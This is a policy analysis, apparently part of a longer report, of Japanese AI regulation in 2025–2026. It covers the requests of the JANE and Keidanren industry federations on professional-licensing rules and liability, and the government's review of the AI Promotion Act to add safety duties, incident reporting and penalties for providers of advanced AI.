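In August 2025 the Justice Ministry said that even a service that summarised existing questions and answers on labour issues in reply to a user might break Article 72. JANE cited this in November as an example of rules that discourage Japanese companies from developing AI.

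JANE gave further cases from its members in its 10 March 2026 response to a government call for information on rules that hinder AI. One company wanted to help users draft articles of incorporation, prepare tax returns and write employment rules, but feared breaking the laws on lawyers, judicial scriveners, tax accountants and labour consultants, among others. Another wanted a chatbot to recommend investments and insurance, but believed it could not offer this even with the necessary corporate licences, because the law requires a qualified person to make the recommendation.

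JANE's main complaint was about fairness. People already ask ChatGPT or Gemini for legal and financial advice, at their own risk. A Japanese company that builds a more specialised service for the same purpose faces legal doubts. JANE wanted the government to state that such services are lawful if they warn users about errors and leave the final decision to them. For Article 72 it proposed three steps:

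- **Short term:** withdraw or revise the Justice Ministry's guidance.
- **Medium term:** create a special exemption, for example under the Industrial Competitiveness Enhancement Act.
- **Long term:** pass a law stating that supplying software does not count as unauthorised legal practice.

The comparison with general chatbots shows that the rules are inconsistent, but not that they should be relaxed. The government could instead apply similar limits to general chatbots, an option JANE itself mentioned in January 2025. A warning label also leaves the risk with users, who may be unable to recognise bad advice.

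Keidanren made a similar request with more safeguards. The Justice Ministry's 2023 guidance suggests that using AI to rewrite a contract in light of the background to a deal may violate Article 72, so companies do not offer such services. One member group told Keidanren that its 20 legal staff spend 8,000 hours a year reviewing 4,000 contracts, and that AI could save at least half that time. As a condition of permission, Keidanren suggested requiring companies to have staff who can judge the AI's output, or requiring lawyers to supervise its development. JANE thought professional supervision or certification would be technically difficult for generative AI.

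A new government council on AI and digital reform listed the relationship between AI and professional monopolies among its topics on 22 October 2026, 日本時事新聞 reported. On 24 November, an expert panel began considering how far AI may do work reserved for licensed people and who is responsible for contracts that AI agents make. The panel plans to settle its basic approach by the end of the year, according to the same newspaper.

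In its March response, JANE also asked for more regulation. A member had developed AI that predicts behavioural symptoms of dementia, but the makers of existing care software would not let it connect to their systems. JANE wanted a rule to stop them from refusing without good reason, at least for AI tools the government had judged useful.

### The next Basic Plan

In June 2026 the government allowed less than a week for comments on its second AI Basic Plan, and JANE again objected in *Submitted Comments on the "AI Basic Plan (Draft)"* (2026). It supported the government's plan to lead by using AI itself, but wanted procurement rules that were easier for start-ups to meet. The draft also called for continual review of AI law, and JANE asked officials to keep self-regulation under guidelines as the basis and to consult industry widely before changing the AI Promotion Act.

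Its one new request was that companies following the guidelines should face reduced liability, or none, if their AI still causes harm. It argued that they would otherwise have no incentive to comply, which is hard to reconcile with JANE's argument in January that reputation could make a voluntary code compulsory. The proposal would also give soft law much more legal force. Because a guideline could then help decide whether an injured person receives compensation, there is good reason to consult on it for longer than a week.

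### Agreement and differences in emphasis

Both federations want Japan's rules to match international ones and warn against "Galapagos" rules, using a Japanese expression for things that develop in isolation from the rest of the world. They also want to protect trade secrets and oppose holding one group of companies responsible for everything that happens with AI.

However, Keidanren and JANE divide responsibility differently. Keidanren stresses that users share responsibility with developers and providers. JANE is more concerned with how responsibility is split between a model's developer and the smaller company that builds a service on it. The difference probably reflects their members, since many internet companies rely on models they did not make.

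Keidanren and JANE also differ in their ambitions for the industry. In 2023 Keidanren called stronger domestic AI development essential and asked for public funding and computing capacity. JANE considers full competition in basic AI technology unrealistic. In *JX宣言2026*, published in July 2026, it urged Japan to combine AI with strengths such as robotics and culture rather than follow the United States and China into a spending race.

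## Whether voluntary cooperation is enough: the 2026 review of the Act

Seventeen months after the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, a Cabinet Office working group met to consider changing it. Its outline of 18 November 2026 would require providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could punish companies that defied its requests or orders, but most companies that only use AI would have no new duties. The reasoning for the change is strong, but the government has published very little about how voluntary cooperation failed.

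### Why the government reopened the Act

The Act requires a review but sets no date for one. One Asia Lawyers noted that the second AI Basic Plan, adopted in July 2026, commits the cabinet to reviewing AI law, including the Act, actively and continually. On 22 October the new council on AI and digital reform, chaired by Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, listed the Act among its five topics, 日本時事新聞 reported. The working group first met six days later. On 9 November Prime Minister Takaichi told a French government conference on AI security that Japan would review the Act and related rules.

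Officials set up the group because they feared that misuse or unexpected behaviour of high-performance AI could put lives in serious danger. According to 日本時事新聞's account of the outline, the group was concerned with cyberattacks, unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption, and terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

Another reason was that some businesses had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16 of the Act, according to the working group's outline. Article 16 lets the government ask companies for information but not compel them to give it. The outline did not name the businesses or describe the inquiries.

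One comment at the first meeting, according to 日本時事新聞's report on the minutes, was that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places and not in others, and that the law might now need to require some disclosure. Another concerned the wording of the Act's article, which refers to cases where AI has already infringed someone's rights. If a company found in testing that its new model could plan an attack on a waterworks, it is unclear whether officials could ask for a report, because nobody would have been hurt yet. The company could also refuse without penalty.

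Binding duties also have a more general justification. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, patients bear most of the harm, while the developer alone pays for the tests that might have prevented it. A developer that spends months on such tests may also lose customers to a rival that skips them. Guidelines solve neither problem, because a company that follows them cannot make its rivals do the same. Sector laws are of limited help because they mostly govern how people use AI. As the minutes record, they set no rules for the stage at which developers build and experiment with models.

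### The members and the companies heard

George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the seven-member working group. The other members are Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University; Naoaki Okazaki, a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo; the lawyers Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura; Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA; and Miho Naganuma, who leads Keidanren's working group on international strategy.

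Ikegai, Tonomura, Naganuma and Atsushi Okada all attended the meetings that shaped the 2025 law, according to the minutes of one of them, 内閣府's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). The government has therefore not simply replaced supporters of light regulation with critics of it. Naganuma's seat also gives Keidanren a direct voice in the review, but outsiders cannot tell which views were hers because the minutes omit speakers' names. JANE has no named representative in the group.

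On 11 November the group heard three Japanese companies (NTT, the start-up Sakana AI and SoftBank's language-model subsidiary SB Intuitions) and three foreign ones (Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan). It heard no hospitals, banks or consumer groups that day. Officials had asked the six companies how they saw and handled the risks, and what hard or soft law they thought necessary. The Cabinet Office published papers from four of them and withheld those of Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan.

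Anthropic Japan said voluntary efforts by developers were not enough. It backed clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. These companies would have to report serious incidents and produce a risk report every six months. Anthropic Japan also wanted countries to accept the same model evaluation and the same report. It asked Japan to count the reports companies already make under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary framework the G7 began in 2023.

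When a developer asks to be regulated, that is some evidence that the rules it asks for would not be too burdensome. But large developers already face similar laws in California and the EU, so matching rules in Japan would raise their costs less than they would for a company that sells only in Japan.

Google wanted Japan to avoid a rigid approach and any duties before release. If the government required incident reports, Google thought they should fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents and cover only cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. Using the existing system would save companies from reporting the same facts twice. Limiting the cases would exclude near misses, as well as an attack in Seoul that used a model also used in Tokyo. A report filed after a biological weapon had caused harm might come too late to be of much use.

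SB Intuitions accepted that the government might require reports but wanted them limited to what was necessary for their purpose, with care for trade secrets. It worried most that rules might not reach services run from abroad, which would put the burden on companies that take precautions in Japan. Google also wanted safety standards to apply to every company, regardless of size, home country or whether it publishes its models' weights (the learned numbers that let others run a model).

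### What the outline would require

Officials had presented a first draft at the meeting on 11 November. It included a safety duty, reports to the government, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. A week later the group circulated an outline that separated two kinds of reporting and gave a larger role to Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which evaluates the safety of AI models.

| Subject | AI Promotion Act today | Outline of 18 November |
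|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | No specific duty | Providers must take measures against the risks covered |
| Reporting | The government can ask for information | Providers must report serious harm and answer government requests |
| Government powers | Guidance, advice and "other necessary measures" | Recommendations and orders on safety measures |
| Penalties | None | For breaching the reporting duty or an order |
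| AISI | Evaluates models | A larger role, not yet defined |

The group rejected direct penalties for what companies do, or fail to do, in developing or using AI. It preferred indirect penalties, which apply when a company refuses a government request. A provider with poor safeguards would first receive a request for information or a recommendation to improve, and would risk a penalty only if it did not respond. The provider would therefore have fair warning and a specific demand to meet or challenge.

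Indirect penalties are weak against harm the government has not heard about. One part of the group's outline listed penalties for breaching the reporting duty, but its explanation covered only companies that ignore official requests or recommendations. Under the second version, a company that hides an accident might escape penalty, since officials cannot ask about an accident they don't know of. The drafters would need to make failure to report an offence in itself, or companies with the worst accidents would have the most to gain from silence. At the first meeting, members had also raised emergency orders and direct penalties as options where public safety is at stake.

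The Cabinet Office had already held three meetings on strengthening AISI between February and March 2026, before this review. The new duties would make the institute's expertise more important, because the government needs someone to judge whether a provider's safeguards work before it can sensibly order better ones.

### Which providers it would bind

Officials separated AI systems above a capability threshold from all others, and specified dangers from all other risks. They saw a strong need for hard law only where a system above the threshold poses a specified danger. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. Hiring software that marks down disabled applicants would therefore stay under existing law, even if it ran on the most capable model available.

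The duties would fall on companies that provide AI as a service. Criminal law already punishes someone who uses AI to write a virus, but officials found that existing laws did not adequately cover the company providing the AI. The group would also consider exempting services that pose little risk by design, such as those that do only one specialised task.

The law would cover foreign providers if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent, though the outline gives no figure. The group reasoned that a Japanese law should cover only services that could do serious harm in Japan, and that a test based on use would help providers recognise their duty. Excluding foreign services would make little sense, because the government appears to have had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

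If a Tokyo start-up built a customer-service chatbot on an American company's model, the American company would have to guard against misuse of the model and report serious harm. The start-up would probably not have these duties, because it cannot retrain the model or see most of its use elsewhere. The group thought that imposing equal duties on companies like the start-up could hold back innovation. This distinction would suit many of JANE's members, for whom JANE had requested lighter expectations.

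However, the group's reasoning holds only if the law ensures that the underlying model is safe. If the start-up instead downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can copy) from a developer with no service in Japan, there may be no regulated company further up the supply chain. The members had raised the problem of open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify. In such a case, nobody takes on the additional responsibility unless the start-up does.

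The capability threshold is also undecided. One option is the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Cabinet Office's comparison also covered US state laws, including California's, which treat models as "frontier" models if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. These laws carry civil penalties of up to $1 million.

With a threshold of this kind, a developer can count its operations and know whether it is covered. But members expected the computing needed to build a dangerous model to fall over time, so such a model might fall below the threshold, and they suggested measuring capabilities too. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack addresses the concern more directly. However, the results depend on who designs the tests, and a company might not learn that it is covered until it has built the model.

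### What stays and what remains open

The working group thought it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, and saw no need to change the policy of promoting both. It also rejected a single law for all AI risks. Its position is close to the 2025 study group's principle that the state should regulate only where voluntary efforts cannot be expected to be enough. The working group has now concluded that they cannot be in one small area.

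In its outline, the group wanted consistency with foreign rules, protection for trade secrets, clear criteria and no duplicate filings. Keidanren or JANE had requested most of these in earlier opinions, but the companies heard in November wanted several of the same things, so the overlap does not show who persuaded the group. The outline partly rejects JANE's June request to keep self-regulation as the basis of AI policy, since self-regulation would no longer be enough for the most capable AI.

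Soft law will continue for other systems. The communications and industry ministries plan to release a new version of the AI Guidelines for Business in March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026). They intend it to cover measures for AI agents and robots, such as limiting their permissions to the minimum and stopping them when something goes wrong. A separate expert group is revising the guidelines' list of risks, but its secretariat withheld its papers from the public at all three meetings from August to October, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026). Withholding them makes it harder for companies to prepare.

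*Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 5 December that the government meanwhile plans to examine more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to make AI easier to use. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, had told the working group at its first meeting that a one-dimensional debate over whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer adequate.

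On 27 November the review moved from an outline of principles to an outline of a bill. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) reports that providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, and that the government could punish businesses that disobeyed its orders. This agrees with the November outline but makes it clearer that the penalty would come after a business disobeys an order.

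The only available figures for the penalties come from *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site that cites no government document for them. Faisal reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year, on-site inspections and a power to name companies publicly. False reports would also be punishable. If he is right, the maximum fine would be a little under two-thirds of the American figure in the Cabinet Office's comparison, and far below the EU's. Public naming would probably harm a large developer more than the fine would.

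The government planned to publish its full reform proposal by the end of the year, according to a Kyodo News report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Faisal reported that the government aims to submit the bill to the Diet's ordinary session in 2027. Ordinary sessions usually open in mid-January.

### Does voluntary reporting work?

The finding on Article 16 shows that voluntary cooperation has sometimes failed, but not how often or how badly. A company that ignored a general questionnaire and one that concealed a dangerous test result would both count as uncooperative. If a developer refuses because it fears for its trade secrets, rather than because it has something to hide, better confidentiality rules might solve the problem without penalties.

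Some companies volunteer information, but they choose what to leave out. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic published cases in September 2026 of people misusing its Claude models, including a Russian intelligence operation that broke into more than 20 organisations.

Even a high rate of cooperation might not be enough. If 19 of 20 developers answer the government's questions and the twentieth refuses because its model gave useful help with a biological weapon, the government still lacks the most important answer. This is the best argument for a legal duty to respond, which places relatively little burden on willing companies and matters most for the rare company that refuses.

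The government could settle much of this by publishing how many requests it has made under Article 16, how many companies refused and what they withheld. It could also check how many of the serious incidents that police, victims or security researchers discovered were ones providers had already reported. If providers had reported nearly all of them, the case for compulsion would be much weaker.

### Would penalties slow adoption?

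The 2025 study group's worry about over-cautious companies came up again at the working group's first meeting, where one comment was that companies will hold back if they cannot tell whether a rule covers them. In June, JANE (2026) had similarly warned that uncertainty over which cases the revised privacy law's financial penalties covered could discourage business activity too much.

This is a good argument for a clear capability threshold, but a weaker one against penalties altogether. The new duties would apply to a small number of providers, while the low adoption figures are for companies that use AI. A hospital or haulage firm would not risk a fine by buying a chatbot, and Japan fell behind in adoption when it had no AI penalties.

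The more plausible danger is that a foreign developer might delay a new model's release in Japan, or leave out some features, to avoid preparing separate safety documents for one market. Japanese users would then be worse off because of a rule that does not bind them. The group's aim of matching foreign rules should reduce this risk.

Penalties could also help adoption if they reassured the public, which was the government's own argument for having a law in 2025. There is little evidence yet for either effect. A useful test would compare when developers release the same models in Japan and in countries without such duties, before and after the law takes effect. Researchers could also survey companies that do not use AI about whether regulation, cost or a lack of skills is stopping them. A change in the national adoption rate would be much weaker evidence, because prices and model quality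 will change at the same time.

### Can Japan enforce rules on foreign developers?

The government says the Act's duty to cooperate already covers foreign companies. The amendment would add orders and penalties, but whether these work against a foreign company will depend heavily on its presence in Japan.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the November hearing and have customers in Japan they would not want to lose, so the government can at least reach them. But an inspector who visits a Tokyo office may find sales staff and no servers or test records. A developer with no office, staff or assets in Japan could ignore a fine. The five items in the outline do not mention blocking a service, though an order might conceivably go that far.

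If the rules were effective only against companies that regulators could easily reach, domestic providers would bear costs that some foreign rivals avoided, as SB Intuitions feared. Users might then move to the less careful services.

The real test would come the first time a developer without a Japanese office refuses to obey an order. Before then, the government could examine how well it has enforced its privacy and consumer laws against internet companies abroad. It could also disclose whether the businesses that failed to cooperate under Article 16 had offices in Japan. If they did, orders and penalties would probably have made a difference; otherwise, the amendment may fail against the companies that prompted it.
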